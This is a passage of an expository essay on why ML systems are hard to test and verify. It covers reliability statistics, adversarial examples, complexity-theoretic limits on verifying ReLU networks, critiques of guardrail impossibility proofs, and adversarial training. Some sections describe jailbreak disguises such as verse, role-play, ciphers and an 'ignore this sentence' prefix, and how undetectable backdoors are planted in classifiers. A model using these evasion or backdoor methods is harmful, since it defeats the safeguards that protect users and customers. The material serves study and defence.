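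*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse on that measure.

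In a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) complained that the RAND study cited neither of the 1993 papers, but did not consider its calculations dated. Koopman (2025) replied that the study was dated because it left too much out. For example, any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Both can be right, since the factors Koopman says the study omits only make the required distance harder to reach. Driverless fleets have covered far more miles since 2016, but with many versions of the software.

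One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which safety-critical software is never credited with a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand, and separate safety mechanisms provide any further reduction in risk. Demonstrating a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which a determined team can run.

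### When someone chooses the inputs

The $3/p$ rule assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Small departures from this do limited damage. Let $F$ be the set of failing inputs and $A$ the distribution in use. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely under $A$ as it was under $Q$, then

$$A(F) \le M \cdot Q(F).$$

If some styles of handwriting become up to ten times as common at the depot in December, the bound on the error rate rises from 6 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000. But an attacker who keeps sending one rare failing input can make $M$ so large that the bound is useless.

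Random testing can leave an attacker with plenty of failures to choose from. If 3 million random perturbations of one picture all pass, the tester can conclude that probably no more than a millionth of the perturbation set fails. But the set contains $10^{964}$ pictures, so as many as $10^{958}$ of them could fail.

Attackers can easily find an input that the system gets wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did with their photograph classifier. A simplified classifier shows why. It multiplies each of the image's 784 pixels by a weight of size $w$, which may be positive or negative, and adds the results. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon w = 28\,\epsilon w$. An attacker who can read the weights moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, which therefore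 rises by $784\,\epsilon w$, 28 times as far. For random noise to raise the total even half as much as the attacker does, at least three quarters of the pixels would have to move the right way by luck, and the chance of this is below $10^{-44}$. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they often behave roughly like a weighted sum.

A tester could instead draw the test inputs from attacks. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to extract dangerous chemical or biological instructions, and used small samples of such queries to forecast the results of larger ones. These forecasts are informative about attackers who keep drawing queries from the same pool. As Jones and colleagues state, their simulated attackers did not adapt, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who switches to a new method.

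### Testing one input from each group

The counts above treat two pictures that differ by one grey level in one pixel as separate cases, but a tester could group similar inputs and try one from each group. Software testers do this routinely, and sometimes it is completely sound. The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, describes dividing inputs into classes, proving that a function that is correct for one member of a class is correct for them all, and then testing one member of each. Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* likewise describes studying a mechanism's internal structure to establish that if certain cases work, the others must work as well. In both accounts, the tester can skip the other members of a group only because of the proof.

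If the set of inputs is small and discrete, grouping them may not be necessary. A lending program that reads 20 yes-or-no answers has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million, and a computer can try them all.

Grouping also works when the system is known to be smooth. Suppose the classifier's score for "7" leads every other score by $m$ on a tested picture, and this lead has been proved to shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then the answer stays "7" for every picture within a distance of less than $m/L$ of the tested one. If $m/L$ exceeds the radius of the perturbation set, a single test covers all $10^{964}$ pictures. But if it is only half the radius, the tester has to split each pixel's range in two, which makes $2^{784}$ groups, or about $10^{236}$. With three inputs, the same split would make only eight groups.

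Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers cannot assume ordinary software behaves smoothly, because its outputs can jump between neighbouring inputs. A neural network's scores usually change continuously, but can change very steeply. In the simplified classifier, a tester who tried random perturbations would see the total move by about $28w$ for each grey level of change, and might take that as the limit. The true limit is $784w$, because $L$ has to hold in the worst direction. Because of this gap, the model gives an adversarial picture a different answer from the original, even though a person would put both in the same group.

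Prompts can be grouped by meaning, but a model's refusal of one prompt is weak evidence that it will refuse the rest of the group. A model may refuse a request for bomb-making instructions and answer the same request in verse. Vassilev lists poetry, role-play and pictures made of typed characters among the disguises that make harmful requests harder for safeguards to recognise. He also notes that putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of a harmful prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore that sentence, makes another harmful prompt, so every group has an enormous number of members. Reliable groups would have to be based on how the model computes its answers, and working them out for a large network can take an impractical amount of computation.

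## Limits from complexity theory and logic

An algorithm might work out from a network's weights how it behaves on a whole perturbation set without running it on each member, just as we can prove that squares of real numbers are never negative without squaring every one. But complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives strong reasons to doubt that any such algorithm is fast for every network.

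### How a logic formula becomes a network

Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace the result with zero if it is negative. This operation, $\max(0, z)$, is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Once it is fixed which units are on (positive) and which are off, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly search for a failing input. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ on-off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so trying them all is hardly better than trying every picture.

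In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued that no shortcut is likely to work every time. They considered the general problem of deciding whether any input that meets one set of linear constraints makes a network produce an output that meets another set. For the digit classifier, the question could be whether any picture in the ball around a 7 gets a higher score for "1" than for "7".

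They compared this problem with 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

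To turn a formula into a network, give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$. If the three terms of a clause have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

If all three terms are false, $y$ is 0. Otherwise $y$ is 1, and the ReLU keeps it at 1 when two or three are true. The network then adds the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses. The total reaches $m$ only if every clause is true, so anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach $m$ could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

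There is a catch, because a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, every term is ½, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the output is $m$ even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units let every value from 0 to 1 through. They repaired the proof by requiring that

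$$\max(0,\, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12,$$

which is true only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Making a network shallow or its weights simple therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

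Failure is much easier to prove than robustness. Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever a failing input exists, there is short evidence for it, such as a list of which units are on. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that there is likewise a short disproof of any false robustness claim, meaning a claim that every allowed input gives an acceptable output. The argument works when the allowed inputs are those in which no pixel changes by more than $\gamma$, but it fails for ordinary straight-line distance because the constraints are then no longer linear. Nobody knows how to give a short proof of every true robustness claim, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is possible. If they are right, no verifier can produce a short proof for every robust network.

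### Networks that nobody designed to be hard

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, every algorithm is slow on some networks. Those could all be unusual networks that encode logic puzzles, while the networks people train to read digits might be easy. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but it still proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, because it could ignore many of the units.

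In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (July 2026), Soltanalian proved that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy, so the difficulty does not depend on the weights being exactly right. By contrast, the simplex method, a popular algorithm for linear programming, is slow on some carefully constructed problems but fast on average once noise is added to them.

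The proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true at once. Soltanalian turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a network whose highest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 if the formula can be satisfied and at most 1,800 otherwise, and the verifier has to decide whether the output ever exceeds 1,900. The proof then adds random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight. The original weights lie between −1 and 1. A larger formula means more noisy weights, but the gap between the two maximums grows in proportion, so the chance that noise changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. If a verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network,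 a fast randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

Soltanalian's result rules out one explanation of why verifiers sometimes succeed, which is that hard networks rarely occur in practice because small changes to their weights would make them easy to verify. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, since the result still starts from the worst possible network and adds noise only to its weights. Fast algorithms also remain possible for networks with few inputs, or where only a few units switch on or off within the perturbation set.

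### Networks with few inputs

The number of inputs matters because of geometry. Each ReLU unit in the first hidden layer divides the space of inputs along a flat boundary, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. With $d$ inputs, $n$ such boundaries create at most about $n^d$ regions, and each further hidden layer can divide every region again. Inside a region the network is linear, so a verifier can go through the regions and solve one linear program in each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this takes about

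$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

steps for a network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, and at most $n$ units in each hidden layer. For one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the formula gives $10^9$ steps with three inputs and $10^{60}$ with twenty.

Ideally, an algorithm's running time would grow as a fixed power of the network's size, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of inputs, $d$. The running time might still double with each extra input. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that network verification is W-hard, which means that it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless a large family of other problems is too. This family includes the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all joined to one another.

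The proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which the points have $k$ colours and the clique must contain one point of each colour. It converts the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only $k$ inputs. If the clique exists, the network's highest possible output is $k + k(k-1)/2$, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. With four colours, for example, the clique exists only if the output can reach 10. Earlier proofs needed many more inputs, so they left open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. If the number of layers is unlimited, verifying even networks with a single input is NP-hard.

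In the version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, Froese and colleagues went further and called enumeration of the regions "essentially optimal". Their claim assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. If ETH is true, the exponent of any verifier's running time must grow in proportion to $d$.

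### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. In Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), another appeared a day later, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced versions in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about

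$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation of ETH removes the support for the claim that enumerating regions is essentially optimal, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. The proofs that verification is NP-hard and W-hard still hold, because neither used ETH. What they imply about running times still depends on other unproved assumptions. One of these, that W-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, is a little less secure now that ETH, which implied it, has been refuted.

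The loss matters because W-hardness is a weaker barrier. It rules out algorithms whose running time has a fixed exponent, but not those whose exponent grows slowly with $d$, such as $\sqrt{d}$. For 1,000 units and twenty inputs, $n^{\sqrt{d}}$ is about $10^{13}$, which a large computer can manage, whereas $n^d$ is $10^{60}$. Before October, ETH ruled out an $n^{\sqrt{d}}$ algorithm. Nobody has found one, but the remaining assumption doesn't rule it out.

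Researchers have quickly proposed replacements. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses a hypothesis by Szeider about graphs whose points form a $k \times k$ grid. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can find a clique with one point from each row in $2^{o(k \log k)}$ steps, which means that finding one takes roughly as long as trying all $k^k$ choices. If true, this would again rule out algorithms for the clique problem whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. It would also restore the lower bound for verification by Froese and colleagues, because they turn a clique problem with $k$ colours into a network with $k$ inputs.

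In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prefer the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are far too slow to contradict this. The networks that Sälzer and Lange construct have one input per variable, so the hypothesis also rules out, for example, verifying every network with $d$ inputs in $2^{d^{0.99}}$ steps times a fixed power of the network's size.

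| Conclusion about verifying ReLU networks | Assumption behind it | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm is fast for every network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No algorithm is fast for every network even on average over small random noise in the weights | No fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP | Open |
| No algorithm keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent | W-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable | Open |
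| The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False, but Szeider's hypothesis would also suffice |
| No algorithm takes only $2^{d^{0.99}}$ steps times a fixed power of the network's size | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open |

The refutation is purely asymptotic, meaning it describes how running time grows as formulas become arbitrarily large, so it doesn't make verifiers faster today. For a million variables, trying every assignment takes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps, while the new algorithm takes about $2^{967{,}000}$, assuming base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1 hidden in the $O$. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Network verification faces the same obstacle, since a formula that describes a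 network needs variables for the bits of its intermediate values.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Text assistants cannot be formally verified to avoid harmful replies, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply. Developers rely on guardrails, such as filters that block unacceptable prompts. In a May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev offers a proof that no set of guardrails can be robust. NIST cited this proof in support of continuous monitoring.

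Vassilev considers the set $\Gamma$ of all prompts that a policy blocks as unacceptable. If prompts can be arbitrarily long, $\Gamma$ is infinite. He defines a checker as a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. He proves that for every such checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker would accept.

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Choose a large number $n$, and for each prompt $x$ in $\Gamma$ consider the statement

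$$T_x: \text{ every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since $\Gamma$ is infinite, $T_x$ is true for infinitely many prompts. A program can search through the prompts in $\Gamma$ and all possible proofs, shorter ones first, until it finds a proof of $T_x$ for some $x$, and then output that $x$. The only part of this program that depends on $n$ is $n$ itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write, so for large $n$ the program is much shorter than $n$ bits. If it found a proof of $T_x$, a program shorter than $n$ bits would output $x$, and $T_x$ would be false. So it never finds one, and the true statements $T_x$ have no acceptable proofs.

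This is sound as a theorem about program lengths, as long as a program can list $\Gamma$. It doesn't support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system produce harmful output. A filter has to classify a prompt as harmful or not, which doesn't require finding the length of the shortest program that prints it. The prompts in the proof also belong to $\Gamma$, so the policy blocks them by definition.

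The theorem applies even to some filters that never miss a prompt they should block. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The blocked set is infinite, a program can list it, and for most of its members nobody can prove $T_x$. The theorem therefore applies, yet the filter catches them all. The theorem also applies to a filter that refuses every prompt. That filter stops all harmful prompts but is useless, and usefulness plays no part in the proof. A proof that guardrails must fail would have to show that no filter can stop all the harmful prompts while letting the useful ones through.

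Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real assistants, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. This version has further problems. With finitely many prompts, a table could list the right decision for each one. Such a table would be far too large to build, but it is logically possible. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so $T_x$ is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because no proof of $T_x$ exists, but the theorem was supposed to produce a *true* statement without a proof.

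In the other case, $T_x$ is true for some prompt, and the argument again needs a search program shorter than $n$ bits. That program has to contain the filter to determine which prompts are blocked. If the filter is a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the program is at least 16 billion bits long. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters per token, has only about 32 million bits. So for any $n$ large enough to produce the contradiction, a program that prints the prompt is shorter than $n$ bits, and $T_x$ is false for every prompt.

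Vassilev may still be right that attackers will keep finding ways past guardrails. The many working attacks he lists are much better evidence for this than the theorem is.

### Filters that judge meaning

Older undecidability arguments come closer to the difficulty, because they concern the harm itself. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies one to filters that classify a model's output by its meaning. Suppose someone asks the text assistant for a program, and the filter has to block malicious ones. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and then deletes all the user's files. If $P$ is harmless, the new program does damage only if $P$ eventually stops. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Rice's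 theorem extends the argument to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

This rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter can still be safe if it refuses every program it cannot show to be harmless. Such a filter will also refuse some harmless programs. The argument also depends on programs that may run forever. If the user's computer stops every program after a minute, a filter could in principle run the program for a minute and check what it does, though it might have to repeat this for every possible input. The digit classifier always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so undecidability does not explain why it is hard to verify.

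Glukhov and colleagues give another argument that doesn't rely on undecidability. A user can ask the assistant to reply in a cipher, so that the filter receives only scrambled text, or can split a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless. A filter could refuse all scrambled text, but the harmless questions are harder to block, because refusing them would also affect people who ask them for ordinary reasons.

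Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result much closer to Vassilev's conclusion. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one takes usefulness into account, since a filter that blocked the harmful prompts would also have to block harmless ones. But it applies only to filters much weaker than the model they protect, so a developer could avoid this limit by using a filter as powerful as the model.

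### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography also limits what anyone can learn by examining a model that someone else has trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. A tester might find a crude backdoor by luck, such as one triggered by a white square in the corner of a digit picture. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a backdoor that the customer could not find with any feasible amount of computation.

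The first backdoor construction uses digital signatures. Someone who holds a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The supplier adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

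In the digit classifier, the signature could be stored in the last bit of each pixel's brightness, since changing those bits makes almost no visible difference. Each picture has 784 such bits, and a common type of signature needs 512. The supplier can then take any picture of a 7, sign the rest of the picture and write the signature into the last bits, and the classifier will read it as a 1. A customer who can only send queries will not find any picture on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they have the original to compare, because finding one would mean forging a signature.

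The backdoored classifier has a practically zero probability of failing under random noise, yet every picture has an almost identical neighbour that it misclassifies. A customer who can inspect the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor than one who can only send queries, because the signature check is part of the network and may be recognisable. Even with the weights, the customer could not produce a picture that triggers the backdoor.

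The same construction gives another reason to think that verification is hard. Anyone with a fast verifier that returned a failing input whenever one existed could forge signatures. A dishonest supplier can make hard-to-verify networks at will by generating new keys, without having to search for rare cases. So even if honestly trained networks turn out to be easy to verify, a customer cannot assume the same of a network from an untrusted source.

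The second construction hides the backdoor from customers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It works for a simple kind of classifier that first computes many waves of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

and then takes a weighted sum of them, with the sign of the sum as its answer. An honest developer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random from a bell curve and trains only the weights of the sum. The dishonest supplier picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every wave by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, and so reverses the classifier's answer.

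Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from ordinary random draws without knowing $s$, if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This problem is closely related to those behind much of the newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The supplier uses clean training data, runs the standard training procedure correctly, and tampers only with the random numbers. This makes the random number generator, which NIST lists among the components an attacker could alter, a serious concern. A customer could insist on random numbers from a source that the supplier does not control.

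Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger result only for simple networks with a random first layer. They give a similar construction for ReLU units under a different assumption, but have no proof for deep networks in which every layer is trained. The backdoors that experimenters create by poisoning training data also lack such a guarantee, so a detector that finds them may still miss one built with cryptography.

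A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. If the signature is stored in the last bit of each pixel, randomizing those bits destroys it and hardly affects how well the classifier reads digits. This fails if the supplier has stored the signature in coarser features of the picture, and adding enough noise to scramble those could make the digits unreadable.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop the idea into methods with proofs. Suppose the correct answers are known to follow a linear rule $f$ with no constant term, though nobody knows the rule's coefficients. Then for any $r$,

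$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

The customer can avoid asking the model about a suspicious input $x$ directly by choosing $r$ at random, asking about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The attacker chose $x$ but could not predict $r$, so neither query is likely to contain the trigger. To remove the effect of occasional wrong answers, the customer repeats this with many values of $r$ and carefully combines the results. The customer needs no access to the weights.

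The defence relies on what the customer knows about the correct answers, and it works whatever the supplier has done to the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of it for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial rule, or to a combination of a few simple wave patterns. Nobody knows such a rule for reading handwriting, let alone for deciding which requests a text assistant should refuse.

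## Experiments with perturbed inputs

Theorems about the hardest possible networks do not establish how any particular trained network behaves. Experimenters can learn a good deal about a network's behavior by attacking it. Random test inputs seldom cause a failure, so experimenters use the network's own calculations to search for an input that does.

### Following the gradient

The search uses the loss $L$, the same measure of how wrong an answer is that training uses. For a picture of a 7, the loss is low when the digit classifier gives "7" a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

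The gradient of the loss has one entry for each pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing all the entries takes only a little longer than running the network. The standard search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Each pixel moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The operation $\Pi_{B(x)}$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, so the picture stays inside the perturbation set.

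Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten such steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 photographs and limited the total change in each colour value to 8/255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the perturbation set has up to $17^{3072}$ members (nearly $10^{3780}$), of which the search visits ten.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an earlier search of this kind to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried. On handwritten digits, such changes, of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. With random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the failures lie in "pockets" that random sampling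 seldom finds.

They also found that some of these pictures fool other networks. Pictures built to fool one network, with changes of 0.065 per pixel, fooled a second network 20.3% of the time, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel never did. An attacker who can't see a system's weights can therefore train a similar network, make pictures that fool it, and send those pictures to the real target.

### How small changes add up

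Early explanations blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness. Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with the score

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where a positive score means "7". If an attacker changes pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. With no pixel allowed to move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can lower the score most by setting $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which shifts it by

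$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

When the weights are all the same size, this is the simplified classifier described earlier, in which an attacker moved the total 28 times as far as random noise typically did. That ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching 388 for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

Such a shift can reverse a confident answer. Suppose all 784 weights have size 0.05 and each pixel can move by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then lower the score by $0.25 \times 784 \times 0.05 = 9.8$. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, lowering a picture's score from 5 to -4.8 reduces its probability of being a 7 from 99.3% to 0.8%.

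Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the inputs to a classifier that used a weighted sum to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25, although people could still read the digits. A single gradient step of the same size also made a neural network misread 89.4% of the digits. ReLU networks are easy to attack because they are nearly linear, a property that also helps them train.

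For the weighted sum, that one step reaches the worst point in the perturbation set, so a failed attack would prove the classifier robust within that set. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so a search can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until an ordinary network classified them as, say, cats with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about ten by the same measure. If the region of images that the network classifies as cats extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones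 had regions with fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, and the random starting images may account for part of the high count, but the explanation fits the finding that attackers rarely need to change an input much.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

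$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the changed picture with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the developer's, to find weights for which even that loss is low on average. In practice, the training program attacks each picture with PGD and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked version correctly. It has to keep attacking as training goes on, because old adversarial pictures may no longer fool the new weights. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each round of training about nine times as expensive.

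Training on random noise takes much less computation than training on adversarial examples but hardly helps against them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. A network they trained on adversarial digits misclassified 17.9%.

If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would prove robustness on the training pictures, but PGD only approximates that maximum. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each of five pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of attacked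 digits and 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. These networks had to be considerably larger than ones that only classify ordinary pictures well.

### Defences that hid the gradient

In the following years, researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, and most failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and got around seven. These had mostly made failures harder to find without removing them.

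The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can disrupt the gradients that projected gradient descent (PGD) uses to find an attack. It can contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels. It can change the input at random, so that the gradient differs on each run. Or it can pass the input through so many stages that the gradient becomes close to zero or extremely large. In each case PGD moves in unhelpful directions or stops, and the measured robustness is high. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can search using a smooth approximation of it, and one who knows about the randomness can average over many runs.

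Adaptive attacks became the expected test after this, but many researchers ran weak ones on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people can't automate adaptive attacks and have to work out how each defence might fail. The inventor of a defence is well placed to do this, but usually hopes the attack will fail.

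### The record on photographs

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model so that results are comparable. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, because developers could tune their models to resist those four.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. In July 2026, the most robust model for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unperturbed photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255. An attacker can therefore turn about a fifth of its correct answers into mistakes. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unperturbed photographs correctly, but ordinary models, like the one that Zhang and colleagues trained, usually score close to zero under attack.

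The record model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that erases small variations in its internal numbers. This step also flattens the gradient wherever it erases a variation, so the model should be tested with adaptive attacks as well as the four standard ones.

Robust models are usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models at this radius scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on unperturbed photographs than ordinary models of the same or similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These averages are approximate because Bunzel often had to estimate the ordinary model's accuracy from a related design. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

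More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial photographs and reached 74% robust accuracy. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that it would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take 25,000 top-end processors about 3,000 years.

The researchers also showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures is also about 90%. Some of these pictures no longer looked like their original class, so the test marked reasonable answers as wrong. The human study was small, but it suggests that some perturbations in the set should change the answer, and that a perfect score on this benchmark would not be desirable.

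### Accidental changes to pictures and prompts

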